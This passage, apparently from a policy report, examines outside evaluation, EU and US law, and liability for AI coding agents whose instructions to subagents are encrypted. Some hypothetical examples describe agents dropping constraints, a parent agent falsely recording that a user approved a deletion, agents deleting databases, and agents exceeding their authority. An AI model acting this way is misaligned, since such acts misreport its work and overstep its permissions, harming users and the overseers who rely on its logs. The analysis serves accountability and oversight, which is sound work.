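| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Narrower than METR's proposal |
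| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow human intentions | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and none covers the accuracy of the logs that Codex users receive.

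Apollo got better terms for publication than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

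### Trade secrets and customers' code

AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors test a model without being able to copy it, giving them a secure room to work in, or holding them to a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. The summer pilot showed that OpenAI could apply similar safeguards to its own code. Distillation is also much less of a risk when one or two people read instructions on OpenAI's devices than when thousands of accounts collect them.

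These safeguards don't settle what evaluators can publish. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers most secret can also be what evaluators need to judge a risk. OpenAI might treat an instruction from one agent to another as a secret even when it is the main evidence of a failure. The auditor could then publish her conclusion but not the instruction, so readers would have to take the conclusion on trust.

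An inspector who reads Codex logs may also see customers' secrets, such as an unreleased product, a security flaw or a password that a command has printed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have avoided this problem by giving agents test tasks. An auditor could build a mock online shop, have Codex work on it and read every instruction without seeing anyone's private code.

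This would also show how often the parent agent drops a constraint, which users currently don't know. If the auditor read 1,000 instructions and found a constraint missing from 20 of them, she could estimate the rate at roughly 1 to 3 per cent for work of that kind. The user with the broken login module needed such a rate to interpret her repeated runs, though she couldn't learn from it what the parent had written in her own session.

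An inspector investigating a particular incident needs the real logs, which test tasks can't replace. She could ask the affected customer for permission and read only the relevant session.

### Too few inspectors, and who pays them

Methods for testing systems with several agents are still new. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that moving from one model to a system of agents adds many sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she says. The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, but they have to cover every kind of general-purpose model and every serious risk.

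Money seems to be a smaller obstacle to audits than staffing. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at their second level would cost a million dollars or more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in building evaluation capacity. Their combined investment would pay for about 400 million-dollar audits a year, many more than there are leading AI companies. Finding enough people who can read a provider's code and notice what is missing will probably take longer than raising the money.

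Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, changed how Codex handles instructions between agents several times in the summer of 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic checks between full audits, which would withdraw a finding if the conditions behind it changed. For Codex, such a check could compare the log with the delivered text after every release.

An auditor's dependence on the company it audits is harder to fix. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. This seems to conflict with a public letter signed by more than 100 researchers. One of the letter's minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, is that evaluators "should not have other significant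 commercial business" with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, which gives it a reason to be tactful. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood edited the structure and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. The two groups stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

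Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

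Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, disclosure of financial ties, and a non-profit body that would supervise auditors under government-approved standards. These measures would reduce the pressure on auditors, but a company could still refuse them access. The Commission doesn't need a company's permission to evaluate a model and can fine a company that obstructs the evaluation. Its inspectors also don't depend on the company for future business. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so it can bring in skills its own staff may lack.

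### Can inspectors stand in for users?

Inspectors can do some checks better than users can. A user can't test whether a provider counts hidden tokens honestly, or whether the instruction in her log is the one the provider delivered. Giving inspectors access to reasoning traces may also be a reasonable substitute for making the traces public. A single trace often fails to explain a particular action, but someone who reads thousands can spot a pattern of misbehaviour.

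Audits are a poor substitute when a user needs the instruction from her own session. She may have to repair a login page within the hour, while an audit takes weeks or months and covers only a sample of sessions. She may also have to explain to her client what went wrong in that session, and she can't do so from an audit finding that Codex usually passes on constraints correctly.

The AI Office also relies on what users can tell it. It has a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act and a separate channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint from such a business can give the AI Office enough facts to open an inquiry. The business can attach the instruction behind a failure to its complaint if that instruction is readable. If it has only an encrypted string, it can describe the damage, but the AI Office would have to decide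 whether to investigate before anyone outside OpenAI had read the instruction.

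## What transparency duties does the law place on coding tools?

The laws that cover coding tools require companies to tell regulators, business customers and the public a good deal about their models and products, but none of the duties described below requires them to let ordinary users read the instructions that one agent sends another. The EU AI Act's logging rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and will then cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, though several blog posts in July 2026 argued that OpenAI's encryption of those instructions breached them.

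The table sorts the main duties by who owes them and to whom.

| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Automatic logs, clear instructions, a means of human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Mainly regulators | Logs kept for at least six months | Same dates |
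| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider of an AI system | People who use it or see its output | Notice that it is AI, and marks on some output | 2 August 2026; for marks on older systems' output, 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office, companies that build on the model, the public | Documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of software | Authorities and users | Reports of attacks; later, secure design and documentation | 11 September 2026; 11 December 2027 |
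| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The public and the state | Safety documents and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |

### Logs for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of what people use it for, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The provider is the company that builds the high-risk system. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on an OpenAI model, the bank is the provider.

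*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must show, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

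The neighbouring articles deal with what people can do with the logs:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Its instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
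- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. It must also follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of these five articles.

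A provider that has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For an agent, this exemption may not last long, because a change like those OpenAI made to Codex in the summer of 2026 could well count as significant if made to a high-risk system.

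### Do encrypted instructions breach the AI Act?

Daniel Vaughan called the encryption "a structural compliance gap" in a post of late July. He gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline, though further down he noted the postponement to December 2027. His table of requirements attributes to Article 12 a duty to record inputs and a minimum retention period of six months. The Act does set that retention period, but in Articles 19 and 26. He also put "full traceability" in quotation marks, and in a second post two days later he quoted "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions". Neither phrase appears in Article 12; he took both from other companies' web pages about the Act. The actual standard is traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which is much more open to interpretation.

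A bigger problem for the claim is that an ordinary coding tool isn't high-risk. Writing code is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Vaughan accepts that the classification depends on how a team uses the tool, but he thinks the case is "straightforward" for teams that build safety-critical software, medical device firmware or financial systems. This confuses the tool with the software it helps write. Suppose a developer uses Codex to write the firmware of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Codex doesn't run in the pump, so if the finished firmware contains no AI, the pump isn't an AI system, however dangerous a bug in it might be. The pump must still meet the documentation and testing requirements of medical device law.

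If the developer used Codex to write a credit-scoring system, that system would be high-risk, and Article 12 would require it to log its own operation. Article 12 would not require the bank to keep the log of the Codex session that produced the code. The bank would still have to describe in its technical documentation how it developed the system, including how it used other companies' tools, but it probably wouldn't have to quote each instruction to a subagent.

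The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether many systems in regulated products are high-risk. The term excludes systems used only for user assistance, automation or convenience in matters unrelated to safety, but always includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a hospital lets an agent adjust the pump's software while patients are connected, that agent would therefore be much closer to the high-risk category than one that helped write the software a year earlier.

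The exact boundary of the high-risk category is still uncertain. According to Paul, Weiss (2026), the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

### When the claim could become true

The argument is much stronger when an agent helps to run a high-risk system. Suppose that in 2028 a lender uses a parent agent to sort loan applications and subagents to assess them. The parent sends each subagent the instruction "Treat gaps in employment as a warning sign", and each subagent returns "approve" or "reject" for the application it assesses. If the instruction is encrypted, the lender's log contains the application and the verdict, but not the criterion in readable form. Applicants who took time off to raise children might be rejected more often, and the staff who oversee the system couldn't see why.

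On a narrow reading, the lender would still comply with Article 12, because the system records an event each time the parent assigns work, and the article doesn't require readable text. But the log is meant to help people identify risks, and here the risk is in the text. Article 13 would be harder to satisfy, because the lender would have to explain to the system's users how to interpret logs that only OpenAI can decrypt. Human oversight under Article 14 would also suffer, since nobody can sensibly override a verdict without knowing its basis.

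*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, supports this broader reading. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a proposed interpretation of the law, which courts and regulators don't have to accept.

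The encryption would matter less if the subagents assessed applications by writing and running a script. The lender could read the script in the log and find the line that penalised gaps in employment. The lender might not know which agent chose the criterion, but it could identify and remove the risk, which is most of what Article 12 requires.

If the log fell short, the lender would be responsible first, since it built the high-risk system. OpenAI's responsibility would depend on what it had agreed to supply. Under the version of Article 25 in the Omnibus, a company that supplies a model, tool or service used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The lender could use that agreement to ask for readable instructions.

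Article 25 also covers a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by handing over documentation and information about known failures. The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that wanted to keep its agents' instructions secret could put such a statement in its terms, and a lender that ignored it could not rely on the duty to obtain those instructions.

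### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers many more coding tools but requires much less. A provider must design its system so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this rule to coding agents that can interact directly with people. The rule does not cover simple code completion.

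No notice is necessary if it is obvious that the user is interacting with AI. The guidelines give the example of a coding assistant available only to professional developers. Codex and Claude Code are also open to hobbyists, so their providers may not be able to rely on that example. If they can't, a line of text at the start of a session would normally be enough.

The rule has more effect when an agent deals with people other than its user. For example, an agent might send a proposed fix to a public software project and then answer the volunteers who review it, who may think they are talking to a person. According to the guidelines, the agent should disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for.

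Under the guidelines, an agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on output from another AI system. A user should therefore perhaps be able to tell that a result came from a subagent, but the guidelines don't require the provider to show the user what the parent agent told the subagent to do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

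Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The European Commission takes the view that this duty does not cover source code or comments that form an integral part of it. Reasoning traces don't need marks because they are intermediate steps. A separate user manual written by an agent may well need marking because it is ordinary text. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

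The marking rule exempts messages between agents only if no person sees them. Read literally, this gives a provider a small incentive to hide the messages, because showing them to users could bring them under the rule. But that would be a poor reason to encrypt them, since the rule is meant to prevent people from mistaking AI output for something else, and someone who opens a log of agents' messages is unlikely to make that mistake.

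### Documents about the model

Article 53 applies to companies that build general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Steptoe (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties for these models.

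Companies that build their own tools on a model are also entitled to some information about it. A start-up that makes a coding tool with GPT-5.6 must be able to learn what the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, what kinds of input and output it handles, and how much text it can process at once. The provider may protect its trade secrets when it supplies this information.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers a standard form for the documentation. Following the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The form describes a model as a whole, so it might record that messages between agents are encrypted, but it has no place for the messages from a particular session. An individual developer who only uses the finished tool has no right under Article 53 to see the form.

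### What software makers must report

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to manufacturers, including companies that sell software under their own name. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026).

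Manufacturers must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. TechTarget (2026) explains that routine bugs don't count, nor do flaws that the manufacturer fixed before anyone exploited them. A manufacturer would not normally have to report a broken login page. It probably would have to report an incident in which a malicious file caused an agent to add harmful code to a product, since severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code.

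The law, as quoted by TechInformed (2026), requires a manufacturer to send an early warning "without undue delay and in any event within 24 hours" of becoming aware of the problem. *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the software company noze, gives two further deadlines, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for a final report. A company that learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are exploiting its app must therefore send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The 14 days start when a fix is available. For a severe incident, the final report is instead due within a month of the fuller notification.

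According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), these duties apply to products of any age, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. But a manufacturer doesn't have to search all its old software for flaws, because the duties begin only when it learns of a problem.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also assess security risks, design products to withstand them, fix vulnerabilities and keep technical documentation. They must maintain a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. A product on the market by then is generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards.

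None of this depends on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If a subagent adds a library with a known flaw, the company that ships the app is as responsible as if an employee had added it. The bill of materials must include the library but doesn't have to record who chose it. The final report on a severe incident must give the likely root cause. "The app accepted expired passwords" would probably satisfy the authorities, although the company would still want to know why an agent had written it that way.

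The program that Codex or Claude Code installs on a user's machine is itself software, so the Act probably covers it too. One of the Act's security requirements comes closer to a logging duty for ordinary coding tools than anything in the AI Act. Where the risk assessment calls for it, a product must record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and let the user opt out. An agent's commands and edits fit that description fairly well, but an instruction to a subagent fits it less well because giving an instruction doesn't in itself access or change data.

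The same list requires manufacturers to protect confidential data, for example by encrypting it. OpenAI could cite this requirement to justify encrypting messages between agents. That would be a good argument for keeping the messages from thieves, but the law doesn't require a company to withhold them from the customer whose project they concern.

### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role.

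Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. An agent that deletes a small company's database would cause far less harm than that.

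SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, but the company must describe and justify its redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for coding tools would be useful. A provider could still withhold an instruction for a good reason, but it would have to tell the user it had done so, explain why, and keep the original in case someone with authority needed it later. OpenAI gave no reason when it encrypted Codex's instructions, and SB 53 didn't require one.

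New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large frontier developers but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In California, SB 813 deals with independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the people who audit them. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers. These measures could improve outside checks on the companies behind coding agents, but they do not give users a right to readable session logs.

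### Banks and brokers

Financial firms have record-keeping duties that don't depend on whether a system is high-risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. A bank must record, test and approve changes to its software. It must also record computer incidents and have procedures to ensure that it identifies and documents their root causes.

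For a bank that uses coding agents, this is a more immediate concern than Article 12 of the AI Act. If a subagent changes the payment software so that some customers pay twice, the bank can document the faulty line of code, the test that missed it and the employee who approved it. That may be enough, but if the bank needs to explain why the agent made the change, to prevent similar changes, the encrypted instruction could leave its explanation incomplete.

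DORA also gives the bank some bargaining power. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank could argue that a tool that maintains its payment software is such a service and ask for decrypted instructions on that basis. It is unclear whether a supervisor would agree, so the bank would do better to settle the point before signing.

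The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep communications relating to their business, generally for at least three years. The rule has long covered emails between employees, but it doesn't mention messages between software agents. An instruction to prepare a recommendation for a client would more plausibly count as a business communication than an instruction to fix a test. According to Daniel Vaughan, the new risks listed in a 2026 report by FINRA, which supervises American brokers, include the difficulty of tracing an agent's decisions and agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority.

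A firm that can't get the original text could tell the parent agent to write each task in a separate file before handing it to a subagent, as Vaughan suggests. He warns that the model may not always comply. Because the model writes the file separately, the file may also differ from what the subagent received, so a firm should be careful about presenting it to a supervisor as a true copy.

### Three cases

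The table applies these rules to a hobbyist who writes a game with Codex, a European bank that uses Codex to maintain its payment software, and the lender whose agents assess loan applications.

| Question | Hobby project | Bank's payment software | Agents that assess loan applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system high-risk under the AI Act? | No | No, not merely because an agent writes the code | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
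| Who must keep logs? | Nobody | The bank, under DORA: software changes and incidents | The lender, for at least six months, as well as its DORA records |
| Must somebody disclose that it is AI? | The tool's provider, unless it is obvious | The tool's provider, though it is probably obvious to the bank's developers | The lender, if the agents deal with applicants directly |
| Does the code need a mark? | No | No | No |
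| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply to the finished software? | Not if the hobbyist gives it away non-commercially | Yes for an app supplied to customers, probably not for purely internal software | Probably not, if the lender only uses the system itself |
| Could encrypted instructions put somebody in breach? | No | Not of the AI Act; possibly of DORA, if they prevent the bank from finding a root cause | Possibly, if the rest of the log doesn't show how the agents reached their verdicts |

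EU consumer law protects the hobbyist, but not the two companies, by banning misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. The European Commission notes that this law applies alongside Article 50. If a provider advertised readable agent logs and then quietly removed them, a paying hobbyist might have a case. Without such advertising, she would have to show that the logs were a main characteristic of the service, which would be hard because most customers have probably never opened one.

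Besides its logs, the bank has to consider its staff, because the Omnibus kept a duty for companies that use AI at work to support their employees' understanding of it. The duty doesn't require any particular level of knowledge, and training can't enable employees to read an encrypted instruction.

The lender has the most to fix, and the Omnibus gives it until December 2027 to do so. It could write the assessment criteria itself and send them directly to each agent, rather than have a parent agent write them, so that it has the original text. It could also choose a model or service that leaves the instructions readable. Either would be safer than waiting to find out whether a regulator accepts ciphertext as a log.

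## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm and the record cannot be read?

When a coding agent causes harm, a person or company is usually still responsible, because somebody built the agent, somebody sold it and somebody gave it access to the files it damaged. An unreadable record makes it harder to prove which of them was at fault. Under EU rules that start in December 2026, a court must presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. That should help injured people, but it will do almost nothing for a company whose business data an agent has deleted.

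### Can nobody be to blame?

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computer systems do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum herself, restate them:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is to blame.
- Bugs: developers shrug off errors as unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor.
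- Ownership without liability: companies own the software but don't answer for the harm it does.

All four can apply to coding agents. A software firm that tells a customer "the AI deleted your records" is using the computer as a scapegoat. Encryption mainly worsens the problem of many hands, because the log no longer shows what each contributor did.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is to blame. In his view, it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by supplying an instruction manual, and responsibility goes with it. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

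Matthias thought that machines that learn while they operate don't fit this scheme. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own program. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

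Matthias's argument fits coding agents only in part. Unlike his lift, the model behind Codex doesn't normally change its own parameters while it works on a user's code. Its actions are still hard to predict, but everyone involved knows that. A company that sells an unpredictable agent has taken a risk, and so has a firm that gives the agent the password to a live database. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

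Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) that the idea of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about responsibility and how technology develops. She also reviews other replies to Matthias. Santoro and others reject the premise that people can't fairly answer for what they couldn't control, since the law already makes them do so in some cases. Nagenborg and others argue that engineers are professionally responsible for risky products. Asaro suggests extending existing law, such as the rules on defective products. If these replies are right, a society can decide in advance who will answer for a machine, however unpredictable it is.

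That seems right for coding agents, which companies choose to sell and use for profit. But the person held responsible may not have made those choices. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and AIhub explains that a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. AIhub adds that people in this position also do much of the work that prevents failures, for which the AI gets the credit.

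Suppose a junior developer approves 300 of an agent's commands in a day, and one of them deletes a database. The log contains her request, the command and her approval in plain text, but the instruction that led to the command is encrypted. Anyone who reads the log will find much more evidence against her than against the model. Partial secrecy can therefore shift blame towards the user, even if nobody intends it.

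### No fault, or no proof of fault?

A gap in evidence, where somebody may be at fault but nobody can show it, differs from a gap in responsibility, where nobody is at fault even when all the facts are known. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether decrypting everything would show who is at fault.

In the earlier example, decrypting the ambiguous instruction "keep the module compatible" would explain how the app broke but might not reveal any fault, since both agents had read it reasonably. If the parent agent had falsely written in the instruction that the user had approved a deletion, decrypting it would reveal a clear failure by that agent.

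When a provider encrypts instructions, it leaves a gap in the evidence. People can easily mistake this for nobody being responsible, because a company can say that AI is unpredictable and nobody could have known, and its customer has no record to contradict it.

The two gaps also need different remedies. If nobody is at fault, the law can still decide who pays for the harm. The law can deal with missing proof by forcing someone to produce it, or by deciding who loses the case if they don't. The EU's new law on defective products provides both kinds of remedy.

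### Which harms do the EU's new rules cover?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, extend the rules to cloud software and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, pre-publication text). OpenAI can therefore be the manufacturer of Codex even though the model stays on its servers. "Mere source code" is not a product, so the code an agent writes probably isn't one until somebody turns it into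 a working program.

The recitals also cover the case of Matthias's lift. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to prove for an agent that deletes files, because providers build sandboxes and approval prompts in expectation of such mistakes. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland won't allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

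The main limit is on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, have a right to compensation, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work at all.

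Suppose an agent damages a freelancer's laptop and wipes its disk. She can claim for the laptop under the Directive because she uses it for both work and private life. She can also claim for her lost holiday photos, including the cost of recovering them, but not for her client's database. If she can restore the photos from a backup for free, she can't claim for them. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination doesn't give her a claim under the Directive on its own, although other laws may.

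These limits exclude most of what coding agents are likely to destroy, because people use them mainly on work files. Other claims depend largely on national law, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains, and on contracts.

There is also a limit in time. The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and Codex and Claude Code were on sale long before then. But a substantial modification counts as a new product, even if it arrives as a software update. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

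1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

An update that lets an agent start subagents without being asked might qualify, but a routine bug fix wouldn't. Until courts decide such cases, users may not know whether the new rules cover the version they have. If the new rules don't cover it, the 1985 directive applies. According to the recitals of the new rules, the meaning of "product" had become uncertain under that directive.

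The Directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting it into national law. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI similarly. Its final report isn't due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

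### When a company won't hand over the evidence

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The European Union makes this easier in several steps:

1. She gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. At her request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
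3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant does disclose it but proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

For an encrypted instruction, step 2 may be the most useful. The court can require evidence in an easily understandable form, and under the recitals a defendant may have to create new documents from what it has. Ciphertext would be unlikely to satisfy such an order. If the customer had zero data retention, OpenAI might argue that it had no evidence to disclose. But if the claimant supplied the encrypted string from the log, OpenAI would need only its key to read it, so a court could reasonably find that the text was at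 OpenAI's disposal.

Calling the instruction a trade secret wouldn't necessarily be enough to withhold it. The court has to consider secrecy when it decides what to order, but it can also limit who sees the documents and who attends the hearing.

Step 4 suits claims about AI particularly well. The recitals give an example of a causal link that is difficult to prove because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She must argue that her case is hard to prove, but she doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make it so. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to set a lower threshold for difficulty, which may conflict with the Directive.

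A court will also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. This won't help most users of coding tools yet, because the AI Act's logging duties don't cover ordinary ones.

A claimant's choice of defendant can determine what she gets to read. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies that aren't parties to the case, including software providers. But such a company can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court won't presume from its refusal that the product was defective. If a claimant sues only the firm that used Codex, OpenAI may be able to keep the instruction secret, which would hurt only her case. If she sues OpenAI and it disobeys a disclosure order, the court will presume that Codex was defective.

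Germany has also added a procedure in which a court-appointed expert examines the secret material, and on the other side only the lawyers see it at first. An expert could watch OpenAI decrypt the string from the log, which would also ease the concern that OpenAI might supply a different text.

Even if a claim succeeds, the instruction may stay secret. A provider that cares more about secrecy than about one payment could accept the presumption and pay. The claimant would get her money but no explanation of what happened, which is half of accountability in Bovens's sense.

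### A right to an explanation, for some decisions

In a few cases, EU law gives people a right to an explanation. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting her credit was very good.

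The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. It also ruled that Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

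The judgment would help some applicants to the lender in the earlier example, whose parent agent had told subagents to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign. If the agents rejected an applicant without any real human involvement, she could demand to know the criterion. The court said that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, and encryption by a supplier probably wouldn't either. The lender also couldn't just send her the subagent's full reasoning trace. If it was true, the lender might instead tell her that her 14-month gap had lowered her score and that she would have got the loan without it.

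But the right applies only when a company uses someone's personal data to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on that person, so a developer whose login page broke can't use it. Even when the right applies, enforcing it can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained itself properly, and the EU court's judgment came more than five years later.

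### The clinic's deleted records

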